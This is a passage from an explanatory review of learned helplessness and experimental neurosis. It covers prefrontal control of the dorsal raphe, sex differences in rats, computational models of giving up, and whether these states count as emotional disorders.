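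### Activating the region

If the prefrontal cortex protects rats by inhibiting the raphe, activating it should protect rats that have no control over the shock. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2008), in *Activation of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex During an Uncontrollable Stressor*, found that it did. Rats given a drug that activated the region during inescapable shock had a weaker raphe response and later escaped well. They were also protected during another session of inescapable shock. Activating the region without shock gave no later protection, so the protection evidently requires both at the same time.

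This is weaker evidence against the old theory than the silencing experiment, because the drug might have prevented the rats from learning that they had no control, in which case they would not become helpless under the old theory either. Still, the two experiments together show that the effect of shock follows the activity of this region, even when that activity does not match the rat's actual control.

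### How immunisation works

Earlier control also changes how the prefrontal region responds to later shocks. In *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006) gave rats the wheel session, then 100 inescapable shocks in a plastic tube a week later. The next day they tested the rats in a shuttle box where they had to cross and come back. Rats that had earlier had control escaped about as well as rats that were never shocked. In other rats that went through the same two stages, the raphe of those with earlier control released only as much serotonin during the inescapable shocks as it normally does when rats can stop the shock. Amat and colleagues compare this to an "illusion of control".

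They then injected one of two drugs at different times. Muscimol silenced the region, and anisomycin blocked its nerve cells from making the new proteins they need to store many kinds of memory.

| Time of the injection | Muscimol | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session with control | Protection lost | Protection lost |
| Straight after the session with control | Protection kept | Protection reduced |
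| Before the inescapable shocks a week later | Protection lost | Protection kept |
| Before the shuttle box test | Protection kept | Not tested |

The protection depends on the region while the rat has control and again during the inescapable shocks, but not during the shuttle box test. It requires new proteins only around the first session. This suggests that the region stores something about having had control, and that the rat draws on it a week later. Anisomycin has other effects on nerve cells, but injecting it before the inescapable shocks left the protection intact, whereas muscimol given then removed it, so anisomycin was not just silencing the region. Muscimol injected two millimetres further forward or back left the protection intact, though that check used only eight rats.

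Immunisation also protects against stressors other than shock. Baratta and colleagues describe rats that had a session in which they could control shock and a week later lost a fight to another rat, which normally makes rats worse at escaping. The earlier control protected them, even though the two events took place on different floors of the building and different people ran them. In another experiment, rats that had control over shock at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later, as adults. A learned habit of turning wheels does not easily explain either result.

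### Stopping the shock and detecting control

Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex could use the wheel because animals can learn a response in more than one way. Research on animals working for food distinguishes two. In goal-directed learning, the animal tracks whether the outcome depends on what it does, as in the two-probability definition of control. If food starts to arrive whether or not a rat presses the lever, the rat presses less. In habit learning, a cue triggers the response, and the rat keeps pressing even when pressing no longer affects whether food arrives or when it no longer wants the food.

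Goal-directed learning uses a circuit that includes the prelimbic cortex (part of the medial prefrontal cortex), the inner part of the dorsal striatum and a region of the thalamus, while habits depend on the outer part of the dorsal striatum. In male rats, shocks they could stop activated the inner part but not the outer. When the Colorado group blocked a receptor needed for learning in the inner part, the rats turned the wheel as well as before but lost the protection. Injecting the same drug into the outer part did not remove the protection. A rat can therefore stop every shock and still not be protected afterwards, if it does so by habit.

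Researchers are less sure how the detection of control reaches the raphe. Different prelimbic cells project to the striatum and to the raphe, although the two kinds lie side by side. Baratta and colleagues suggest that the thalamus links them, because its fibres spread widely through the layer of the cortex that contains both. When the group activated the thalamic region artificially, the cells projecting to the raphe became active too. This fits the idea, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens when a rat turns a wheel.

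### What the new theory claims and what it keeps

In 2016, Maier and Seligman argued that passivity is the "default, unlearned response to prolonged aversive events" and results from serotonin activity in the dorsal raphe. They proposed that an animal overcomes it by learning that it has control, because the medial prefrontal cortex then inhibits the raphe. They also argued that experience of control can change this pathway so that the animal expects control in later situations.

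Passivity is the "default" response only to prolonged aversive events, since animals are active at first. On the new theory, the yoked dogs of 1967 stopped pressing their panels because of the shocks' effect on their brains, and they did not have to learn that pressing was useless.

The new theory keeps the definition of control and the claim that animals are sensitive to the difference between the two probabilities. It also keeps a role for expectation, but it says that animals learn to expect control, and that this expectation protects them. The theory can allow that an animal sometimes learns it has no control, but it denies that the passivity after shock depends on such learning.

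In 2023, Baratta and colleagues went further, arguing that control protects a rat only if it activates the prefrontal circuit during the unpleasant event. They also argue that control has benefits beyond preventing harm. Rats that had stopped shocks with the wheel a week earlier were better than unshocked rats at pushing others off a warm spot on a cold floor, and they held the spot for longer. The yoked rats held it for about as long as the unshocked rats.

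### Female rats

Nearly all the early circuit work used male rats. When the Colorado group gave females the same procedure, they learned to turn the wheel as well as the males, but turning it did not protect them. They became as fearful, unsociable and bad at escaping as their yoked partners, and their raphe was just as active.

The females seem to have learned to turn the wheel as a habit. Shocks they could stop activated the outer striatum more than the inner, the reverse of the pattern in males. Dopamine, another chemical messenger, stayed high in their prelimbic cortex throughout the session, while in males it soon fell. Inactivating the outer striatum, which supports habits, gave females the protection that males had, and so did blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prelimbic cortex. The prefrontal pathway that inhibits the raphe therefore evidently works in females too. *Inhibition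 of a Descending Prefrontal Circuit Prevents Ketamine-Induced Stress Resilience in Females* (2018) supports this, reporting that a single low dose of the anaesthetic ketamine, given a week before inescapable shock, protected female rats, but not when the experimenters inhibited the pathway.

These results count against the old theory in the same way as the silencing experiment, since the females had control and used it but still became passive. They also limit the new theory, because shock produced passivity in both sexes but control alone protected only the males in this procedure.

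Levy, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns in female rats*, measured corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone, in groups of eight. In males, blood levels rose equally with and without control, to about 42 and 41 micrograms per decilitre. In females, they reached 49 with control and 64 without. So control lowered the hormone in the blood only in females, although it protects behaviour only in males. The females' prefrontal cortex and striatum showed no such difference. Corticosterone in the blood is therefore a poor guide to whether control has helped an animal.

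### Objections and recent work

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a commentary in a Chinese psychology journal, disputes the reversal. It argues that helplessness involves losing an expectation of control, and that laboratory rats may have no such expectation to lose because they have never controlled much. If so, the usual triadic design would miss what happens to a student who fails one exam after another. The commentary proposes giving animals a long period of control, then a long period without it.

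The immunisation experiments already used that order, and they gave the opposite result. Rats that had control and then lost it coped better than rats that had never had it. However, they had only one session with control and one without, and a long run of failures might eventually remove the protection. Stroebel's monkeys deteriorated after he put their lever out of reach, which is a reason to test this. The objection is therefore fair for gradual loss of control, but it doesn't show that the old explanation of the original experiment was right.

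Another difficulty is that many animals never become helpless. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026), a review, describes uncontrollable stress as reliably producing helplessness, but *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD and Their Correlates in Mouse Models of Depression* (2022) cites a study in which only 22% of mice became helpless. About a third of the dogs in the 1960s experiments also escaped normally. These animals had no control over the shocks, so they can't have learned from them that they had control. Perhaps they had learned it earlier, or their brains reacted less strongly. Until the reason is known, "default" should mean only that helplessness often follows long shock, since not every animal develops it.

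*Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions under threat* (2026) supports one part of the account. The experimenters inhibited the medial prefrontal cortex with light and found little effect on animals' ability to avoid a threat, much as the silenced rats could still turn the wheel. A reviewer noted that they had not fully checked how well the inhibition worked, so other regions or remaining activity might have sustained the behaviour. The study tested behaviour during the threat, so it leaves open whether the inhibited animals would have been more passive afterwards.

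Recent reviews differ more in wording than in evidence. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* (2024) accepts the prefrontal account and notes that it is based on male rodents. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (2024) still describes animals as giving up once they learn that escape is impossible, as the original theory did. The main silencing and activation experiments come from Maier's own group, so an independent repetition of the 2005 experiment would add more than another review.

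### From rats to human depression

Experimenters use shock partly because they can start and stop it at once and give two animals exactly the same amount, which is impossible with a fight or with crowding. But this restricts the animal evidence to brief, repeated pain. Hiroto and Seligman's volunteers did badly after unsolvable problems, which are very different from a hundred shocks to the tail, so the same process may not have made them fail. Uncontrollable food would be a useful test of the two theories, since the new one gives no reason to expect passivity from something pleasant.

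Evidence from people is mixed. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* (2021) found the effect described in its title in brain scans of volunteers. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions to stressors over and above objective control* (2025) found that control over an unpleasant stimulus limited the rise in negative feelings in women but not in men, the reverse of the finding in rats. The men reported weaker feelings overall and thought they had more control, so real control had less to improve. An earlier brain-scanning study had found similar prefrontal activity in both sexes. The results suggest that the difference between male and female rats may not carry over to people, and they do not support the idea that control doesn't help women.

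Some of the effects of shock that most resemble depression also occur whether or not rats can stop the shocks, so a theory about control can't explain them. The rats lose some of their preference for sugared water, a common measure of lost pleasure, and run less in an exercise wheel. The passivity that the theory does explain usually lasts two or three days after a single session, while human depression often lasts for months.

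Baratta and colleagues nevertheless draw a lesson for therapy. Since only goal-directed learning protected rats, they argue that therapists should teach people to examine their thoughts rather than build habits, and that cognitive therapy should do better than behaviour therapy. They call this translation speculative, and the step from rats to therapy is weak. In their example of behaviour therapy, a therapist encourages a man rejected by his fiancée to talk to attractive strangers. If some respond well, he learns that his actions affect what happens, which is the kind of learning that protected the rats.

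## How can a learner come to stop trying?

A learner has reason to stop trying when it expects the benefit not to be worth the effort or risk. Psychologists and modellers have expressed this idea mathematically, mainly to explain how shocks that a dog couldn't control in a hammock could affect its later behaviour in a shuttle box. Their most common explanation is that the learner estimates how controllable situations are in general, and that an uncontrollable session lowers the estimate. This accounts for much of what the dogs did, but a low estimate alone can't explain why dogs with no earlier shock escape so readily. Another theory holds that learners give up because trying rarely helps, whether or not they have control.

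### Control as a difference between two probabilities

The difference between the two probabilities that define control also measures how much control a response gives:

ΔP = P(outcome | response) − P(outcome | no response)

For the dogs tested in 1967, the outcome can be defined as the shock stopping within the next second. ΔP was then close to 1 for a dog that could stop the shock by pressing a panel, and 0 for a yoked dog, whose shocks ended at times the experimenters had fixed.

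Maier and Seligman drew the possibilities as a square, with the probability of the outcome after a response on the horizontal axis and its probability without the response on the vertical axis. ΔP is the first probability minus the second, so if the outcome follows half of all responses and also comes 20% of the time without one, ΔP is 0.3. On the diagonal, the two probabilities are equal and the response gives no control. Below the diagonal, responding makes the outcome more likely. Above it, ΔP is negative, but the animal still has control because it can make the outcome more likely by not responding, like the dogs that could end a shock only by keeping still. An outcome is uncontrollable only if ΔP is 0 for every response the animal makes.

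ΔP describes the apparatus, not the animal's beliefs about it. A dog has to estimate both probabilities from a limited number of shocks. In a new place it has no observations, so its first decisions there depend on what it already believed.

### Carrying a belief to a new situation

Bayesian models describe how a learner should revise its starting belief, called a prior, when it gets new evidence. Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan (2009) proposed that control could be treated as a prior about what kind of environment one is in. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Learned helplessness and generalization*, applied this approach to transfer between situations. The learner estimates how controllable situations are in general and uses that estimate when it meets a new one.

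A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could make one learner give up and not another. Suppose a learner's belief about the share of situations that are controllable is a Beta(a, b) distribution, as if the learner had already met *a* controllable situations and *b* uncontrollable ones. The distribution's average is a/(a + b), and each uncontrollable session adds 1 to *b*. Suppose also that trying always brings relief in a controllable situation and never in an uncontrollable one, that relief has a value of 1, and that the effort of trying has a value of −0.4. Trying is then worthwhile only if the learner puts the chance of control above 0.4.

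| Starting belief | Average before | Average after one uncontrollable session | Gain from trying, less its cost | Still tries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | −0.07 | No |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 8/11 = 0.73 | +0.33 | Yes |

Both learners would have tried before the session, which was the same for both. The second keeps trying because its long record of control outweighs one bad session. Its estimate would fall below 0.4 only after eleven such sessions.

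This fits the cage-reared dogs, which had probably had little control over anything and stayed helpless after fewer shock sessions than the mongrels got. The example also reproduces immunisation. If the first learner has a controllable session before the uncontrollable one, its estimate rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.50, so it still tries.

### No evidence without trying

Once the first learner stops trying, its estimate can't recover. If it sits through a shock it could have escaped, it sees just what it would have seen if escape were impossible. A mistaken belief can then last indefinitely, even though the learner reached it by reasonable steps. This could happen to any learner that sees only the results of the actions it takes, possibly including an AI system trained by reward.

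Dragging the helpless dogs across the barrier gave them the missing evidence. In the example, a single success would be enough, since it raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.50, but the real dogs had to be dragged many times. Other dogs escaped once on their own and then stopped jumping, which is hard to explain if all they lacked was evidence.

A Bayesian learner might dismiss one success as luck. Suppose that in uncontrollable situations shocks happen to end just after a jump 20% of the time. A learner that thinks control has a probability of 0.33, then jumps and gets relief, should raise its estimate for that situation to:

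0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2) = 0.71

It should therefore jump again. A learner that started at 0.05 should rise only to 0.21, which is too low to justify a second jump. This explanation works only if one session in the hammock made the dogs much more pessimistic than the learner in the table.

The dogs weren't pessimistic about everything, though. Maier and Seligman describe a typical helpless dog that ran about frantically for some 30 seconds of its first shock in the shuttle box, then lay down and whined. Such dogs occasionally jumped the barrier between trials. When the experimenter opened a door on the far side at the end of the session, a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often bound across to get out. If the dog had held a single belief about all situations, we would expect it not to bother. The belief would have to concern shock in particular, and the model would need a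 rule for deciding which situations are alike.

People who fail may also ask whether they or the situation caused the failure. *Socially informed control inferences inform generalisation of control beliefs*, a preprint, tests whether watching other people succeed or fail helps them tell. Someone who fails alone may have more reason to expect failure elsewhere than someone who fails where everyone else does.

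### The value of trying something new

The example in the table counts only the immediate gain, but trying also gives information that is useful later. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, a 2008 conference paper, worked out how a belief about control changes the value of that information. They treated control as the repeatability of outcomes, meaning how likely an action is to bring the same result again. Their learner predicts the next reward *r* from an action it has taken *N* times by mixing a flat guess with its record:

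P(r) = [α × B(r) + N(r)] / (α + N)

Here B(r) is the guess, which treats all rewards as equally likely, N(r) is the number of times the action has brought reward *r*, and α is the weight of the guess. With a small α, the learner expects results to repeat, which Huys and colleagues call a belief in high control. With a large α, it learns little from experience.

Their illustration uses two slot machines that pay between 1 and 5. The learner has played the first machine five times and received 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. It has never played the second, so it expects 3. If it has one play left, it should choose the first machine, whatever it believes about control. If it has two plays left and results repeat exactly, it should try the second:

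- Playing the first machine twice is worth 6.4.
- Playing the second machine first is worth 3. If it pays 4 or 5, the learner plays it again, and otherwise it goes back to the first machine. The second play is then worth 3.72 on average, for a total of 6.72.

If results don't repeat, a good first play doesn't help predict the next, so the new machine has no advantage. A learner that believes it has little control therefore has less reason to explore, even when it would lose nothing by exploring.

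Huys and colleagues tested the idea on 17 healthy people and 15 with major depression. Each person visited 100 rooms of an imaginary casino and made eight choices among slot machines in each room. An untried machine was always available. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the last 50, to imitate a loss of control followed by its return. The model gave people's actual choices an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for a simpler learning rule and 0.37 for chance. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected less control, particularly in the last 50 rooms.

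This supports the idea that people differ in their expectations of control, but it doesn't show that the erratic rooms lowered those expectations. Everyone had the erratic rooms first, so there was no comparison group. The healthy volunteers could win up to $50, while the patients, for ethical reasons, were not paid, which might have affected how carefully each group chose.

Repeatability is also a poor substitute for ΔP. If every shock lasts exactly five seconds whatever the dog in the hammock does, each action has a perfectly repeatable result, but the dog has no control. Huys and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they chose the simplest measure for mathematical convenience.

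Believing that it has little control could also discourage a learner from thinking. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) presents a model in which mental effort is worth more when a learner believes it has more control. When the simulated learner perceived little control, it became less likely to repeat a choice that had been rewarded or to avoid one that had led to a loss. Patients with major depression show the same pattern. This might help explain why some dogs escaped the shock once and then stopped escaping. An animal that expects its actions to make no difference has little reason to work out which of them ended the shock.

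### Why a low starting belief is not enough

Nearly all dogs with no earlier shock learned to escape in the shuttle box, starting with the same frantic running as the helpless dogs. The default-passivity account therefore can't be translated into these terms by giving every animal a low prior that experience of control raises. Suppose all dogs start at Beta(1, 2), an average of 0.33, and that this is too low for them to try. A session with control raises the average to 0.50, and one without control lowers it to 0.25. The dog that had control then tries and the other doesn't, as Seligman and Maier found. But a dog with no earlier shock stays at 0.33, so this version wrongly predicts that it will sit through the shock.

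The default-passivity account must therefore include the claim that prolonged shock itself makes the animal passive. A simple way to model this is to keep the belief at 0.50 for all dogs and let a long session of shock raise the effort of trying from 0.4 to 0.7, unless the dog detects that it has control.

| Earlier experience | Low starting belief only | Shock raises the cost of trying | What dogs did |
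|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.33 against 0.4: passive | 0.50 against 0.4: tries | Escaped |
| Shock with control | 0.50 against 0.4: tries | 0.50 against 0.4: tries | Escaped |
| Shock without control | 0.25 against 0.4: passive | 0.50 against 0.7: passive | Mostly passive |

A raised cost also better explains why helplessness produced by one session fades, because the cost can fall as the brain recovers, whereas the counts in a Beta distribution don't change with time. "Cost" here means anything that makes an animal less ready to act, such as the serotonin release described earlier, and the animal need not calculate it.

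*Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) describes a model in which an innate reaction competes with planned action. A simulated rat sees a red or a black cue and can press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing. After the red cue, pressing the lever always prevents a shock. After the black cue, pulling the chain prevents it 20% of the time and nothing else works. The innate reaction is to do nothing, and it grows stronger the worse the rat expects things to be after a cue.

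At first the rat chooses planned actions at random. It soon learns to press the lever after the red cue. After the black cue it still gets shocked most of the time, so its tendency to do nothing grows. Doing nothing brings more shocks, which strengthen the tendency further. The rat becomes passive even though its actions matter (ΔP for the chain is 0.2). Lloyd and Dayan (2016) similarly describe hard-wired defensive reactions operating alongside reasoning that uses expectations of control.

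To explain transfer to a new place, Rigoli and colleagues also include in their model the rat's general estimate of its control. After every trial, this estimate moves towards the control the rat had on that trial, whichever cue it saw. When the estimate is low, the innate reaction has more influence. In this explanation of helplessness, the passive response is therefore unlearned, as in the 2016 theory, but an expectation learned from uncontrollable shocks releases it in new situations, much as in the older theory.

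### Giving up because trying rarely pays

Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, proposed that whether a learner keeps trying depends on how often exploring is rewarded, not on its belief about control. An animal with no control also gets few rewards for trying, so most helplessness experiments can't separate the two explanations. Teodorescu and Erev tried to do so with a computer game.

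They gave each of 120 students a grid of 120 keys and 100 turns. Students lost 1 point for pressing a new key and had a fixed probability of winning an 11-point reward. Pressing an old key didn't change their score. The probability of a reward was 10%, 20% or 100%, depending on the student. Half the students played this game. Each of the others was yoked to one of these students for the first 50 turns and got a reward whenever their partner did, whichever key they pressed. They still lost a point for each new key. For the last 50 turns, their own key presses determined their rewards, as they did for the other students.

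With control, exploring was always the best policy on average. Even at 10%, a new key was worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points. The results depended on the probability of a reward:

- **At 10%**, both groups explored less as the game went on, from about 70% of turns to about 40%. Students who had always had control gave up as much as those who hadn't.
- **At 20%**, students with control kept exploring on about 70% of turns. The yoked students fell to about 40% and stayed low after they regained control, which is the usual pattern of helplessness.
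- **At 100%**, the yoked students explored less while they had no control, but caught up as soon as they regained it.

Teodorescu and Erev explain this by supposing that people judge an option from a few remembered attempts. When rewards come 10% of the time, the chance that none of three remembered new keys gave a reward is 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 51% when rewards come 20% of the time. At 10%, most such samples therefore make exploring look like a pure loss, although its average return is positive. The students' sense of control didn't match their behaviour either. They rated how much their actions mattered similarly in all conditions. A less direct measure, based on their predictions for another player, differed between the groups only at 100%, where no lasting helplessness appeared.

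This is good evidence that people can give up while they have control. It also suggests why it was hard to produce helplessness in rats when the task was easy. Maier and Seligman report that rats previously given inescapable shock had no trouble when one press of a bar ended the shock, but failed when it took three. A single press works at once, but when three are needed, the first two seem to fail.

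It is weaker evidence that belief in control plays no part. At 20%, past lack of control did make a lasting difference, and the measures of belief may have been too crude to detect why. Players also lost points rather than feeling pain, so the game can't show what long exposure to shock does.

Hew and Bramley's *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) reports a result that points the other way. In their game, 93 people moved one of two sliders to keep a third variable inside a target zone. Each move lost them 1 point, and each moment in the zone earned 5. During three training rounds, moves had strong, regular effects for some people and weak, erratic effects for others. The target zone was large for some and small for others. In three later rounds everybody had the same strong control, but people trained with weak control made about 4.6 fewer moves per round, out of a possible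 30. The size of the zone made no significant difference.

However, weak control also made moves less likely to bring a reward. Judging by Hew and Bramley's counts for the training rounds, a reward followed 28% of moves with strong control and a large zone, and 17% with a small one. With weak control the figures were 10% and 5%. Teodorescu and Erev could therefore say that the people who gave up were those whose moves had brought rewards least often. They would still have to explain why a smaller zone, which roughly halved the rewards in both conditions, had no clear effect on later moves. Hew and Bramley also note that zone size is an imprecise way to vary rewards.

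Both sides of this dispute have trouble explaining the rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex, which became passive even though their efforts reliably worked. If silencing the region stopped them from storing a record of this success, either theory would still need to explain why lacking that record makes a shocked rat passive but not a rat that was never shocked.

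## Are these states emotional disorders?

Experimental neurosis meets most reasonable criteria for an emotional disorder, at least in the animals that stayed disturbed for months. Learned helplessness after a single session of shock meets fewer. Uncontrollable shock has emotional effects, but the passivity usually fades within days and may be how a healthy animal responds to harm it could not avoid. There is a separate dispute over whether helplessness in people is a model of depression, and much of the evidence comes from students who were not ill.

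### What the experimenters measured besides failure

A dog's failure to jump a barrier is poor evidence of emotion, because an exhausted or confused dog would fail too. In the work on neurosis, experimenters also noted racing hearts, wide pupils, refused food and animals that kept away from the flock. These signs are more convincing, but most came from experiments that had no suitable comparison group. The helplessness researchers could do better, because they could compare animals that had the same shocks and differed only in control. Maier and Seligman collected the results up to 1976:

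- **Bodily signs.** Weiss's yoked rats, which had more ulcers than the rats with control, also defecated more and drank less. Hokanson and colleagues gave volunteers a symbol-matching task and an average of one shock every 45 seconds. Some volunteers could take a break whenever they wanted, and yoked volunteers got the same breaks at the same times. The yoked volunteers had consistently higher blood pressure, though both groups had equal rest.
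- **Feeding.** Mowrer and Viek shocked rats while they were eating. Rats that could end the shock by jumping in the air later ate more than rats that could not end it. Other researchers disputed this result.
- **Social behaviour.** Two rats that receive shocks in a small enclosure will often fight. Rats that had earlier had inescapable shock fought less than rats that had had escapable shock or none. In unpublished work, dogs that had inescapable shock as puppies lost out to other dogs when they competed for a coffee cup of dog food that only one nose could fit into.

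Maier and Seligman called the human research on arousal complex and inconsistent. The signs in animals also conflict, since ulcers suggest a more agitated animal and reduced fighting suggests a more subdued one. Seligman's proposal that depression replaces fear would explain this, but it is doubtful because fear and passivity evidently occur together. In later experiments in Colorado, yoked rats froze more than other rats in tests of fear a day after the shocks, when they were also bad at escaping.

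### Emotion as readiness to act

Dogs can't report what they feel, so a useful definition of emotion for these experiments has to refer to something an observer can detect. In *Emotion in Man and Animal* (1946), Hebb used "emotion" for a state of the nervous system that an observer infers from behaviour and that disposes the animal to particular kinds of action. He explicitly did not mean a conscious experience, or any one pattern of movement or glandular activity.

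The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda developed a similar idea in *The Emotions* (1986), where he defined an emotion as a change in readiness for action. Fear, for example, prepares an animal to avoid a threat, whether by running, hiding or keeping still. This readiness tends to interrupt other activities and persist despite distractions, a feature Frijda called control precedence. His definition also covers general rises and falls in readiness, such as the loss of interest in doing anything that often comes with grief.

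The philosopher Andrea Scarantino revised this account in the 2010s. In his motivational theory, an emotion is a system that takes priority in controlling action and whose function is to reach a certain kind of goal, such as safety from a threat. It can prepare actions or block them. His version is stricter than Frijda's, because a drop in activity counts as an emotion only if it serves a goal.

If helplessness is an emotion in this sense, it should affect a whole class of actions and not just one trained response. There is good evidence that it does. Maier and Seligman describe an experiment by Braud and colleagues in which mice first received shocks that some could escape by climbing a pole. All the mice then had to swim out of a flooded alley, and the yoked mice, which had been unable to escape the shocks, were the worst at it. Rosellini and Seligman trained rats to run down an alley to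 a box of food and then left the box empty, which rats find unpleasant. Rats that had earlier received escapable shock, or none, readily jumped out of the empty box, while rats that had received inescapable shock stayed in it. Swimming, jumping and running are very different movements, but all of them would have ended something unpleasant.

Helplessness can be an emotional disorder even though some of the dogs jumped the barrier between trials or ran out when a door opened. Emotions are usually about something, so a person who is afraid of flying will still board a train. If helplessness were a general lack of energy, we would not expect the dogs to run for the door.

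A more serious difficulty comes from the 1984 experiment in which helpless rats failed to escape because they moved too much. If helplessness were a state that blocks action, it should have helped them. A defender of Frijda could say that the rats were agitated and that agitation is also a change in readiness, but then almost any disturbance of behaviour would count as an emotion. Frijda's account therefore fits the dogs' passivity in the shuttle box but fits helplessness as a whole only loosely. On Scarantino's account, the purpose of the passivity also matters, and that depends on whether keeping still after unavoidable harm is useful.

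Experimental neurosis is easier to classify when the animal was afraid. Wolpe's cats resisted the cage, refused food in it and were calmer in rooms that resembled it less, so their state directed many kinds of behaviour towards avoiding one thing. The dog that squealed and struggled in front of the ellipse is harder to classify, because none of its actions served an obvious goal.

### A learning deficit, or plain fear?

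One could object that inescapable shock makes animals worse at learning and that "emotional" is the wrong word for this. The best evidence for the objection is the maze in which shocked rats made more wrong turns, and the experiments in which a small change in timing removed or created the failure. Miller and Seligman found something similar in students, who sorted cards against the clock while the experimenter secretly decided whether they would succeed on each of ten trials. Students who had earlier heard noise they could not stop barely changed their estimates of their chances after each success or failure, while other students changed theirs a lot. When the task seemed to be a guessing game, the groups did not differ.

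The students had trouble connecting their own skill with the result, which can be explained without supposing that they were upset. But poor learning does not explain ulcers or high blood pressure. Uncontrollable events seem to cause both the learning problems and the physical ones, so it is equally hard to defend calling helplessness purely emotional or purely cognitive.

Another objection is that the animals were just frightened. In experiments published in 1984, Mineka, Cook and Miller compared the fear that rats acquired during escapable and inescapable shock. Rats that could not escape became more afraid, but when a brief signal marked the end of each inescapable shock, their fear was about as low as that of rats with control. Although the signal gave them no control, it predicted a period without shock. In 1985 Overmier and colleagues reported that safety signals could also reduce ulcers,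 much as an effective response does.

If fear accounts for the results, the state is certainly emotional, but it is a familiar emotion that needs no new name. The signals also weaken the claim that only control protects an animal. A rat that ends a shock by turning a wheel also learns exactly when the shock will stop, which may account for some of the benefit of control. This is unlikely to account for all of the benefit, because rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex became passive even though they also turned the wheel and felt the shock stop.

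### Loss of control and loss of prediction

In 1978 the psychologists Susan Mineka and John Kihlstrom used these ideas to reinterpret the older work, in *Unpredictable and Uncontrollable Events*. They argued that the experiments of Pavlov, Gantt, Liddell, Masserman and Wolpe had something in common that the experimenters had overlooked. In each, events that mattered greatly to the animal became unpredictable, uncontrollable or both. An event is predictable if a signal changes its probability:

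P(event | signal) ≠ P(event | no signal)

Control is defined the same way, with the animal's response in place of the signal. An animal can have either prediction or control without the other. For example, a dog that hears a tone before every inescapable shock can predict the shock but not control it.

The dog with the circle and the ellipse fits Mineka and Kihlstrom's proposal well. At first, food always followed the circle and never the ellipse. If the two shapes came equally often and the dog could no longer tell them apart, it would see a round shape that was followed by food half the time, although the experimenter had changed nothing about the feeding. The dog recovered when the easy ellipse made food predictable again, and broke down when the hard one returned.

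The proposal can also explain why the dog lost the easy discrimination. Maier and Seligman cite an experiment in which pigeons that had seen two colours unrelated to food later tended not to distinguish between two tilted lines, though one of the lines predicted food. An animal that has found signals useless may pay less attention to other signals. Hearst's experiment on rats links uncontrollable shocks to the loss of a discrimination more directly. Rats that had learned which of two stimuli signalled food stopped distinguishing them while receiving uncontrollable shocks, but not while receiving controllable ones.

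The proposal partly explains Masserman's cats. By the exact definition, they still had control over the air jet, because a cat that left the box shut was never hit. But they lost the ability to eat safely and to predict what would happen when they lifted the lid. This loss could have mattered a great deal, and Masserman observed that cats with a working switch recovered more readily, which supports the idea that control helped. However, the explanation needs both halves of the proposal, and "unpredictable or uncontrollable" covers a great many situations.

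Petrova's excitable dog does not fit Mineka and Kihlstrom's explanation, that animals break down when they can no longer predict or control important events. The dog broke down during the long waits, although food still came after every signal. It had never controlled the food, so it could not have lost control of it. Mineka and Kihlstrom could answer that the food became less predictable because its timing kept shifting. But Petrova lengthened the wait in the same way the second time, and the dog stayed calm.

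Mineka and Kihlstrom's proposal has to concern the loss of control rather than its absence, since Pavlov's healthy dogs had no control over their food either. Stroebel's monkeys did lose control, and that experiment is the closest to a test. A proper test would apply the triadic design to experimental neurosis. One animal would go through a hard discrimination with some way of ending or postponing the trials, and a yoked partner would get the same trials with no way to do so. The proposal reinterprets old experiments in which nobody had varied control or predictability separately, so it is more useful as a guide to what to test than as an established explanation.

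### Hebb's criteria

Hebb wanted to know whether animals could have a neurosis in the sense doctors use for people. In 1947 he proposed that a neurosis is an undesirable emotional condition that is generalised and persistent, occurs in a minority of the population and does not come from gross damage to the nervous system. Generalised means the condition appears outside the situation that produced it.

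| Hebb's criterion | Liddell's chronically disturbed sheep | Dogs after one session of inescapable shock |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | Yes | Yes, when escape is possible |
| Emotional | Yes, judging by heart rate and startle | Partly |
| Generalised | Yes, to the barn and pasture | To other places and dangers, but not to all activity |
| Persistent | For months | No, usually gone by 48 hours |
| In a minority | Liddell kept no clear count | No, about two thirds of shocked dogs |
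| No gross brain damage | Yes | Yes |

Hebb himself thought the experimental neuroses failed the test of generality, though the sheep in the barn are evidence against him.

Requiring that a neurosis occur in a minority makes sense for illnesses that arise in ordinary life, because a condition that nearly everyone has is hard to call abnormal. The requirement is odd for a condition that an experimenter causes. A broken bone is still an injury even though most people who fall from a roof break one. A better requirement would compare the shocked dogs with dogs in general, since only about 5% of dogs that had not been shocked earlier failed to escape.

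Hebb's own examples were two chimpanzees at the Yerkes laboratories, where staff kept daily records of each animal from infancy or soon after. Alpha, aged twelve, suddenly began refusing any piece of food more than about an inch long, though she was very hungry and would eat the same food cut small. The fear took two years to disappear and came back a year later. Kambi had spells of up to eight months in which she sat hunched against the wall, took little interest in food and hardly responded to people. Two other chimpanzees who grew up with them in the same conditions stayed well. Hebb could find no event in either animal's life that explained the change. These two disorders, which nobody had induced by training, satisfy his criteria better than most of the laboratory neuroses do.

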